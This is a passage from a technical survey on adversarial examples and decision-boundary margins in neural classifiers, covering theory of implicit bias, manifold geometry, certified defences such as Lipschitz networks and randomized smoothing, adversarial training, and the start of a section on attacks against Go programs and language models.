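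For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. Making w as short as possible while keeping every score at 1 or more therefore maximises the usual margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In a two-layer network, the distance depends on how quickly the score changes around each input, and the network with the smallest parameters does not necessarily have the score that changes most slowly.

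### Smaller weights, thinner margins

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training inputs in d dimensions. Each input has a single nonzero coordinate, in a different position for each input, with size √d (100 when d = 10,000). Half of the inputs are positive examples. They compare two networks that have one neuron per input and give every input a score of exactly +1 or −1.

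In the robust network, neuron j computes 0.02xⱼ − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive. Any other coordinate would have to rise from 0 to 50 before its neuron became active, so no change shorter than 50 flips a label.

In the fragile network, neuron j computes 0.01xⱼ. The weights into the neurons are half as large as in the robust network and the biases are zero, so the fragile network has the wider margin in parameter space. But it lacks the biases that kept irrelevant neurons switched off in the robust network, so any increase in those neurons' inputs activates them. An attacker can flip a positive input by raising the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs by slightly more than 0.02 each. An increase of exactly 0.02 lowers the score by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1, which brings it to zero. The whole change has a length of about 1.4, less than 3% of what the robust network withstands.

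### Two theorems on trained networks

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow leads to similar fragility when the training inputs are few and nearly perpendicular. They assume that all n inputs have length √d and that each label has a fixed share of the examples. They also require n to be at most about d/(3p), where p is the largest inner product between two inputs. A network with one neuron per example can then withstand every change up to a fixed fraction of √d. But every stationary point of the margin problem, for a network of any width, mislabels every training example after a change whose length is proportional to √(d/n). The attack subtracts a multiple of

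y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n

from a positive example, or adds it to a negative one. This direction depends only on the training data, so it works on every example and on every network that training could converge to. Attacks on real networks also often work on many images and many networks.

For random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem covers only about ten examples, so Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on much larger random datasets, with up to about 32,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Moving inputs along a single direction, by a distance well below √d, still flipped the predictions for at least 92% of the training examples. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the experiment couldn't test accuracy on new inputs.

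Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data form k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, with normally distributed noise around each. With at least k ln²d training examples, a network at a stationary point almost certainly labels nearly all new inputs correctly. A robust network exists that withstands changes up to √d/8. It has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clusters. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a change proportional to √(d/k), again in a single direction, makes the trained network mislabel nearly all new inputs.

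A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Suppose its weight vector w is the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. If the centres are perpendicular, each scores +1 or −1, and w has length √(k/d), so each centre is √(d/k) from the boundary. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, that distance is 20, while the midpoint between two centres is about 71 from each. The linear classifier's score depends on all 25 directions, whereas the robust network's score depends on only one near any input. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network, although nonlinear, is also sensitive to all k directions.

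If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be just as accurate here and much more robust, so the data contain enough information for a robust rule. The trained network is also fragile at any width, so making it as large as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for a smooth fit isn't enough to produce one.

### Why neurons learn averages

Gradient flow reaches its stationary point only in the limit of infinite time, but *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps. It proves that, with similar clusters and very small starting weights, each neuron ends up pointing at the average of the cluster centres of one class. The network then has almost perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at a perturbation budget proportional to √(d/k).

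Min and Vidal had conjectured this result in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) and traced it to the ReLU function. When the starting weights are small, each neuron first turns towards a direction in which it responds strongly to one class as a whole. Suppose the class has 25 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. A neuron of length 1 pointing at one centre has a response of 1 to that cluster and 0 to the others, for a total of 1. If it points instead at the average of the 25 centres, its response to each cluster is only 0.2, but the total is 5.

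They proposed a polynomial ReLU, which in effect raises these responses to a power p. With p = 3, the neuron that points at the average has a total response of 25 × 0.2³ = 0.2, while the neuron that points at one centre still has a total of 1. The two totals are equal at p = 2. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that for any p above 2, gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier without adversarial examples if the clusters are tight and the network starts from suitable small weights.

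They also showed that no classifier can reliably withstand changes of length √2/2, or about 0.71, when the centres have length 1. The most accurate classifier in effect picks the nearest cluster centre and comes close to this limit, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this task. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a network with p = 3 was also nearly optimal. A linear classifier, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network and a network with the tanh activation function all failed to become robust, so adding layers or switching to an arbitrary activation isn't enough.

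More detailed labels can have the same effect as a new activation. Li and colleagues proved that if the training labels specify the cluster as well as the class, gradient descent on a ReLU network learns the individual centres and produces a robust classifier. They then trained deep networks to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust at this task than networks trained with only two. Ten labels are still far from enough, because ordinary ten-class networks have a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual perturbation budgets. The theory could account for this if each class contains many clusters.

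However, averaging would need a great many clusters to explain this fragility on its own. With perpendicular centres, averaging over k clusters makes the margin √(k/2) times smaller than the best possible one. Suppose the centres for CIFAR-10 were 22.6 apart, like two random points in the cube of possible images. The best margin would be 11.3, and reducing it to 0.25, a change that takes nearly every image across an ordinary network's boundary, would require about 4,100 clusters. A space of 3,072 dimensions doesn't have that many perpendicular directions. If the centres were only 10 apart, about 800 clusters would be enough. Averaging may therefore explain part of the fragility of image networks, but the perpendicular geometry assumed in the theorems can't easily explain all of it.

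### A wide margin that training approaches slowly

Sometimes the most robust boundary does solve the margin problem in parameter space. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to it. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary after t steps of gradient descent is still at a distance proportional to 1/ln(t) from 0.

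The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows roughly like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the constant and the step size are both 1, the boundary is about 0.07 from the best position after a million steps and about 0.036 after a trillion.

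Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to have the same problem. In the example, though, the margin after a million steps would already be 93% of the best possible one. The slow rate matters more when the starting weights leave the boundary far from the middle, and no one has shown that it explains margins as thin as those of image networks. Still, it is a reason to doubt that longer training alone will make a network robust.

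### Directions in which the data don't vary

All these proofs concern two-layer networks and artificial data. Geometric explanations assume less about the network. They start from the observation that natural images seem to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise the codimension, the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the surface. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images have an effective dimension of about 28, so the codimension would be over 3,000.

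A classifier has perfect clean accuracy if it is right everywhere on the surface, but to be robust it must also be right at every point within ε of the surface. These points form a tube that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. Ordinary training examples lie on the surface, so the network learns nothing from them about the rest of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier makes no errors on the surface, and that a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to perturb an input.

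*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows how gradient descent can leave a network's weights unchanged in directions perpendicular to the training data. All the training inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin, and training changes only the first layer. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the surface, so the perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value.

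These leftover weights make the score change as an input moves off the surface. The starting weights in the paper have a variance of 1/d, and each output weight is +1/√m or −1/√m. If half of the neurons are active at an input and the surface has few dimensions, the random weights give a slope of about √(1/2), or 0.7, off the surface. An input with a score of 1 is then only about 1/0.7 = 1.4 from the boundary, while an input in 3,072 dimensions with coordinates of about 1 has a length of about 55.

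Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is similar in shape, lying close to the data and almost parallel to them. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a curved version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their account, training first brings the boundary close to the surface of natural images. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that the boundary passes just above the images of one class and just below those of another. The shortest path across the boundary is then roughly perpendicular to the surface, and an image moved along that path doesn't look like the other class.

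However, the directions in which images vary little can still contain information about an image's class. Prach and Lampert's networks could classify CIFAR-10 fairly accurately from such directions alone. Training may therefore make a network sensitive to these directions because they help it classify images, so the sensitivity need not be left over from its starting weights.

### Adversarial examples on the surface

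Some adversarial examples stay on the surface. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) generated images of letters from a small set of parameters, so they knew the surface exactly. For other image sets, they used trained generators to approximate it. Ordinary attacks tended to leave the surface, but when the researchers searched only among images that the generator could produce, they still found small changes that caused errors.

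Errors on the surface became rarer with more training data, much as ordinary test errors do. Robustness to unrestricted attacks was not closely connected with test error. This suggests that the same network can make errors both on unusual but possible images, which more data helps to correct, and just outside the set of possible images, where more data of the same kind may not help.

The attack on Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres also found errors on the data surface, since it never left the inner sphere, so adversarial examples can occur without a large codimension. With photographs, an image may seem to be off the surface only because the generator used to approximate that surface can't produce it.

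### The simplest rule that works

A network may also be fragile because it ignores information that would give it a wider margin. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) constructed datasets in which several coordinates each determined the label perfectly. A classifier could use one coordinate with a single threshold, but needed more thresholds for the others because the label alternated between several bands. Networks with ordinary training relied almost entirely on the simplest coordinate.

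They found the same pattern in images made by joining a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Each digit was always paired with the same type of vehicle, so either one was enough to determine the label. Replacing the digit with a random one reduced the trained network's accuracy to about chance, while replacing the photograph had almost no effect.

Ignoring features makes the margin smaller. Suppose nine coordinates are all +1 for one class and all −1 for the other. A boundary that uses one coordinate has a margin of 1, while a boundary that uses all nine equally has a margin of √9, or 3.

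This is compatible with feature averaging, in which the network combines too many features, because the datasets are different. In the clusters, each input contains only one of the features, so sensitivity to the others only gives an attacker more features to exploit. In the datasets of Shah and colleagues, each input contains all the features, and using several of them would make the network more robust. In both cases, the trained network behaves much like a linear classifier, although a more complex and more robust rule exists.

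Nakkiran argued in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) that robustness may require a more complex rule. He constructed tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate, even under random noise, but only a more complex one is robust to attack. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict among simple classifiers even though the task allows both. The lower bounds on network size for robust classification are a stronger version of this argument. These results concern what a network can represent, but the clustered-data theorems show that a network with enough neurons to represent the robust rule can still fail to learn it.

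### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same network, but they predict different things about its attacks.

| Cause of fragility | Direction of the attack | Would it transfer to a network with new starting weights? | What should widen the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | Against many features of the class at once | Yes | Labels for subgroups, or a suitable activation |
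| Leftover starting weights | Off the surface of the data | No | Smaller starting weights |
| Simplicity bias | Along the simplest predictive feature | Yes | Making the network use more features |
| Too few neurons | No particular direction | Not necessarily | A larger network |

Standard attacks made for one image network often fool another, which suggests that leftover starting weights aren't the main cause of fragile boundaries in these networks. Each network starts from different random weights, so attacks that exploited only the leftovers would rarely transfer. Nakkiran constructed special attacks that hardly transferred at all, so networks also have weaknesses of their own, and leftover weights could be one source of them.

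A more direct test would vary the size of the starting weights. If the data lie on a flat surface, each attack splits exactly into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. If leftover weights cause the fragility, smaller starting weights should make the perpendicular part less effective and widen the margin. Feature averaging should remain, because the theorem by Li and colleagues assumes very small starting weights. The attack in that theorem is a combination of the cluster centres, so it lies within the flat surface that contains them. The test would be less clear for photographs, because nobody knows the exact surface they lie on.

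Training the same network in two ways helps separate the effect of capacity from that of training. Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks trained differently. Their comparison shows that ResNet-50 is large enough for a much more robust boundary than ordinary training gives it, although an even more robust boundary might require a larger network.

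## Does making a classifier smoother make it robust?

Ordinary training leaves the boundary too close to natural images, so researchers have tried to move it away by making some part of the classifier smoother. Their methods limit how fast the score changes, average the answers over random noise, flatten the loss around each image, or widen the margin directly. "Smooth" means something different for each method. All of them can increase robustness, but only as far as they widen the margin, which a smooth score or a smooth surface doesn't guarantee.

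### Limiting how fast the score changes

Béthune and colleagues build their 1-Lipschitz networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. The activation function sorts the numbers in pairs, which changes their order but not their values. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is also at most 1.

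A score of 0.3 then certifies that no ℓ2 change shorter than 0.3 alters the label, with no extra computation. For an ordinary network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the product of the layers' bounds is usually too large to give a useful certificate.

The constraint prevents training from raising the scores without moving the boundary. A score can be large only far from the boundary, so a loss that rewards large scores also rewards wide margins. By itself, the constraint neither restricts the boundary's shape nor widens the margin, as the snowflake and the scaling argument showed.

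How much it rewards them depends on the loss. With labels y of +1 and −1, the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where τ, the temperature, is normally 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by multiplying its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. At a low τ, the loss is almost a straight line over the range of possible scores, and minimising it amounts to maximising the average of y f(x). This average adds the certificates of correctly classified examples and subtracts those of misclassified ones.

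Maximising a classifier's average margin, meaning its score times the true label (+1 or −1), can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the two labels are equally common and all examples lie on a line. The negative examples are at 0 (51% of them) and 2 (49%), and the positive ones are at 1 and 3, half at each. A signed distance with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 makes no errors and has an average margin of 0.50. The score f(x) = x − 0.5 has an average margin of 0.51, although it mislabels all the examples at 2, or 24.5% of the data, because the large margin at 3 outweighs those errors. Béthune and colleagues prove that in some problems where the classes don't overlap, the score with the highest average margin has an error rate close to 50%.

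Raising the temperature τ puts more weight on examples near the boundary, and therefore on accuracy. With a suitable τ, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default temperature for these networks' reputation for poor accuracy.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing makes a robust classifier out of any base classifier that copes well with noise. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, many times over, and returns the base classifier's most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 change shorter than

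R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters this answer. Here p_A is the probability of the most frequent label under the noise, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the sphere theorem. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. With 0.8 and 0.2, it is only 0.21.

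The proof uses the base classifier that is easiest to attack among those that label 99% of the noisy copies correctly. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, 2.33σ from the input. Moving the input 2.33σ towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, so half of the noisy copies fall on each side. After the same move, any other base classifier that started with 99% would give the right label to at least as large a share of the copies. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only the two probabilities are known about the base classifier.

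The method is closely related to Lipschitz networks. With two labels, Φ⁻¹(p_A) acts as a score that is zero on the smoothed classifier's boundary. Cohen and colleagues, citing later work, note that this score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the score by that bound gives the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Averaging removes small pockets of error because few noisy copies land in them, but it doesn't move a flat boundary that is in the wrong place. Smoothing a linear classifier, for example, leaves it unchanged. The base classifier must therefore already have a wide enough margin to label most noisy images correctly, even though the noise is very strong. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, roughly 170 times the certified radius of 0.58.

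The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, with the best noise level they found for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certificates come from sampling and hold only with high probability. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

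The guarantee suits ℓ2 changes much better than ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Certifying that radius with p_A = 0.99 takes a σ of about 0.75, and noise that strong would obscure a small image whose pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

### Flattening the loss

Smoothness of the surface is harder to impose, because a penalty on the boundary's curvature would first require finding the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead penalised the curvature of the loss around each training image. Their method, CURE, compares the loss gradient at an image x with the gradient a short step away and adds

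‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

to the training objective. Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the input, h is the length of the step, and z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly.

They justify the penalty with a bound on the margin. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the label changes, that its gradient has length g, and that its greatest curvature is ν. If a quadratic describes the loss well near the image, the margin is at least

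(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1),

and exactly that if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With g = 1 and c = 1, the margin is 1 when the curvature is close to zero and 0.5 when it is 4. But with no curvature, the margin is c/g, so doubling the slope also reduces it to 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the claim in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The formula allows both explanations, because the margin under a nearly linear loss shrinks as the loss gets steeper. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had a flat boundary and still failed on 99% of attacked digits.

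On CIFAR-10, CURE achieved much of the effect of adversarial training without using adversarial examples. The attacks in this table used 20 gradient steps, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | WideResNet, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
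| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

From these results, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a driving cause of robustness and not a by-product. Their experiment is better evidence of this than a correlation, because they changed the penalty and robustness changed as a result. But training could also have reduced the slope of the loss, since halving every gradient would cut the penalty to a quarter. The researchers point out that earlier penalties on the slope alone hadn't produced much robustness on complex datasets, which suggests that curvature matters. The results still concern the curvature of the loss, and they don't show that a less curved boundary would be more robust at the same distance from the images.

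A flatter loss also makes an attack easier to compute. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single-step attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%, while 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%. After they trained the network further on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. A single step was now nearly as effective as 20, although both attacks succeeded less often than before.

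*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) found the same combination on ImageNet. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat, needed a median of four steps against an ordinary ResNet-50 and two against an adversarially trained one. The changes it found had an ℓ2 size of 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one. Flatness also helps attackers who can see only the network's answers, because they estimate the boundary's direction by assuming that it is nearly flat. With a limited number of queries, these attackers therefore still needed larger changes against the adversarially trained network, but the difference was smaller than the seventeenfold one DeepFool found.

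### Training against attacks

Adversarial training aims at the margin directly. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, credit the standard formulation to Madry and colleagues. It minimises the average, over the training examples, of

max loss(f(x′), y), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, an attack uses several gradient steps to search for the worst x′ for each image. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point, and the process repeats with new attacks on the changed network. Because the search can miss the true maximum of the loss, adversarial training doesn't certify that the network is robust.

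TRADES, a widely used variant, separates accuracy from robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary. Counting inputs gives a quantity that jumps, which gradient descent can't minimise, so they replace both errors with smooth upper estimates. For two labels, the training objective becomes the average of

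φ(y f(x)) + max φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The function φ is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is small for large positive inputs. The product f(x) f(x′) is negative if the attack changes the label, so the second term is large for images close to the boundary. A smaller λ increases the loss when the label changes, which favours robustness over accuracy.

The second term of TRADES does not use the true label. If the network calls a cat a dog, ordinary adversarial training pushes its prediction for the attacked image towards "cat", whereas the second term pushes it to call nearby images dogs too. Only the first term trains the network to correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% in a setting where the defences in an earlier review had reached at most 47%.

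### Is the best robust boundary smooth?

Adversarial training also makes the boundary more regular in theory, although its objective has no explicit term for the boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, considered an ideal learner that can choose any region for the positive label and minimises the robust error itself. They wrote the robust error as the clean error plus ε times a "nonlocal perimeter". This penalty is essentially the boundary error in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

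The penalty behaves like a perimeter because the inputs near a boundary form a strip. Suppose the data fill a unit square evenly and a perfect classifier has a straight boundary of length 1. With ε = 0.01, the strip extends 0.01 on each side of the boundary and holds 2% of the data. A winding boundary of length 3 would have about 6% of the data in its strip, as long as its folds aren't too close together. Minimising robust error therefore favours a short boundary where there are data, but a boundary can wind through an empty gap without increasing the penalty.

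Sharp spikes are never needed for robust accuracy. Suppose the positive region has a spike so thin that no ball of radius ε fits inside it. An attacker can move any input in the spike out of the positive region, so the spike adds nothing to robust accuracy on positive examples. It can only reduce robust accuracy on negative examples, because an attacker can move nearby ones into it. Relabelling the spike as negative therefore can't increase the robust error. Trimming all such parts leaves a union of balls of radius ε, which has no outward corners.

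Bungert and colleagues proved a stronger result for ℓ2 attacks. For every budget above zero and every data distribution, some optimal boundary has a tangent direction at every point, and this direction changes continuously along the surface. Other optimal boundaries may be less regular. For example, the rapidly oscillating wave between two lines of data and the straight boundary halfway between them are both optimal at a budget of 0.5, because neither has any robust error.

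It is less clear whether every optimum is smooth under stronger assumptions. In *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning*, an abstract for a talk on work in progress, Morris announced that the boundary has continuous curvature if the density of the data is continuous and bounded. In their 2026 paper, Morris, Murray and Stinson are more cautious, noting that one can't assume any regularity of the robust optimum in advance.

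That paper instead bounds how far the robust boundary can be from the boundary with the lowest clean error. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the lowest-error boundary has bounded curvature, and to √ε if it may have corners. These bounds assume that data occur on both sides right up to the boundary, so they don't cover classes with an empty gap between them. With bounded curvature, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. The finite-sample version can require up to about ε^(−3d) examples, which is 10³⁰ for ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

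A very small budget ε mainly affects which of several equally accurate boundaries is optimal. As ε shrinks to zero, the robust optima approach the shortest of the boundaries with the lowest clean error, according to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022). This result assumes that the shortest boundary is regular enough, and it gives length more weight where data are dense. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (2024) describes how the boundary moves as ε grows from zero. In a mean curvature flow, the most tightly bent parts move fastest, so wrinkles straighten out and small islands shrink. An island of positive inputs with a radius below ε can disappear from the robust optimum, even if every label in it is correct.

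Attacks can also add substantial error when the true pattern is irregular in just one direction. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that the error from limited data depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness in different directions, while the extra error from attacks depends on the least smooth direction. With smoothness 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the harmonic mean is 1.6, but the extra error from attacks depends on the smoothness of 1. In the worst case, this extra error remains even when the learner knows the distribution exactly.

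### Flat near the data, complex overall

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Paiton et al. measured flatter boundaries near the data after adversarial training. But Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, conclude that robust boundaries are more complex, meaning they consist of more flat pieces. An example with three points shows how both can be true.

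If two negative examples are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a positive one is at (0, 0.2), a single straight line can separate them, but its margin is at most 0.1, because the positive example is only 0.2 from the line joining the negative ones. The positive example is 1.02 from each negative one, so a boundary halfway between it and each of them has a margin of 0.51. That boundary is a V made of two straight pieces that meet at (0, −2.4), which is 2.6 from the positive example. The V is straight where it passes closest to each example, so curvature measured near the data would be zero for both boundaries, although the robust one has an extra piece.

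Kienitz and colleagues looked for such arrangements in real images. For each training image, they found the closest weighted blend of its neighbours from another class, which corresponds to the point (0, 0) in the example. If the blend is closer than half the distance to the nearest neighbour, the boundary must bend to keep a wide margin. In CIFAR-10, they found 132 blends that were closer to their image than half the smallest distance between any two images of different classes. One ordinary network gave 52% of these blends the same label as the original image, and a robust counterpart did so for 93%. In another pair of networks, the figures were 62% and 79%.

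These figures fit the V-shaped picture, but they are indirect evidence, because they come from a small number of points and don't count the pieces of the boundary. Also, most of the blends were blurred images with no recognisable object, so they may have no right answer.

### Thick boundaries

Boundary thickness is a measure that combines the position of the boundary with the slope of the score. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) defines it using the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. It is the average length of the part of that line where the network is only moderately confident, for instance where the probability of the original label exceeds that of the new one by between 0 and 0.75. With suitable choices of the range and the endpoints, boundary thickness reduces to the margin.

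On CIFAR-10, networks with thicker boundaries were more robust to blur, noise and other common image corruptions. In adversarially trained networks, thicker boundaries were associated with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, while the margin could not be used to distinguish networks with different gaps. Five common techniques, including early stopping and penalties on large weights, increased thickness. So did mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions.

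But thickness depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its boundary. In a linear classifier whose weights have length 10, the range from 0 to 0.75 gives a thickness of 1.95/10, or about 0.19. Doubling the weights and the bias halves the thickness without moving the boundary or changing any label. Training could therefore increase thickness just by making a network less confident, though thickness is still useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways.

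### How robust are the best classifiers?

Robust accuracy has improved much since the first versions of adversarial training, though partly through larger networks and more training images. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy and 94% clean accuracy in 2024. They also fitted scaling laws relating robustness to network size, the amount of data and the quality of artificially generated images. From these laws, they predicted that robust accuracy would plateau at about 90%, and suggested that going far beyond 74% by scaling alone would be impractical. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the RobustBench leaderboard lists a 2023 network with about 60% robust accuracy and 79% clean accuracy.

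These figures come from attacks, so the true values may be lower. Certified accuracies are lower bounds on the true values, but researchers usually report them for smaller changes. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks had a certified accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.14, less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget. Cohen and colleagues' 49% on ImageNet is for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, but those images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images.

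### When a classifier is too insensitive

A classifier that always gives the same answer is smooth in every sense, and no attack can change its output. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem where this constant classifier is also the most robust choice. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always reach the next stripe. The constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%.

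This definition of robustness wrongly assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. If a person would change their answer at a distance of 0.3 from an image, a classifier that keeps the same answer everywhere within a radius of 0.5 must be wrong somewhere within that radius, so a certificate for that radius would prove that the classifier makes an error.

The same conflict can arise in the example with three points. The robust boundary labels (0, 0) positive because the positive example is closer to it than either negative example is. If (0, 0) lies on a continuous band of negative inputs between the two negative examples, that label is wrong and the straight line classifies the point correctly. The three examples aren't enough to determine whether such a band exists.

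Kienitz and colleagues argue that robust training introduces wrong labels in this way when the budget exceeds the distance to the closest blend. For ℓ2 changes, that distance is 0.578 in CIFAR-10, just above the usual budget of 0.5, but only 0.255 in SVHN. They found that training with larger budgets reduced robustness and accuracy on new images. The 132 close blends are unlikely to explain much of the reduction in CIFAR-10, since they come from 450,000 combinations of an image and another class. Robust training also becomes harder as the budget grows, even when the labels are correct.

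*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct evidence that networks ignore changes that matter to people. The researchers combined a network's class scores for one image with the rest of its output for another, then ran the network backwards to recover the corresponding picture. The picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

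In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that defences can make this fault worse. They made small changes to images that led human judges to assign a different class, but robust networks kept their original answers. Some of these networks were certified not to change their answer under such small changes, and the certificates were valid even though the answers were now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust. A network can keep relying on such a feature after a small change has altered what the image shows.

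## Do larger and more capable systems still fail on constructed inputs?

Most of the classifiers described so far are image networks that do their task no better than people. A much more capable system might have fewer errors for an attacker to find. Scaling alone seems unlikely to raise the robust accuracy of image classifiers much, but Go allows a stronger test because the best programs play far better than any human. Language models allow another test because researchers can vary their size and the computing time they use. A "smooth" boundary would again be one with a wide margin, but board positions and sentences have no obvious measure of distance, so researchers measure how often an attack succeeds and how much computation it takes.

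### How a Go network resembles a classifier

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network gives a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The estimated chance of winning works like a classifier's score, with positions above 50% counted as won and those below as lost, so the decision boundary is at 50%. The natural distribution consists of positions from KataGo's games against itself.

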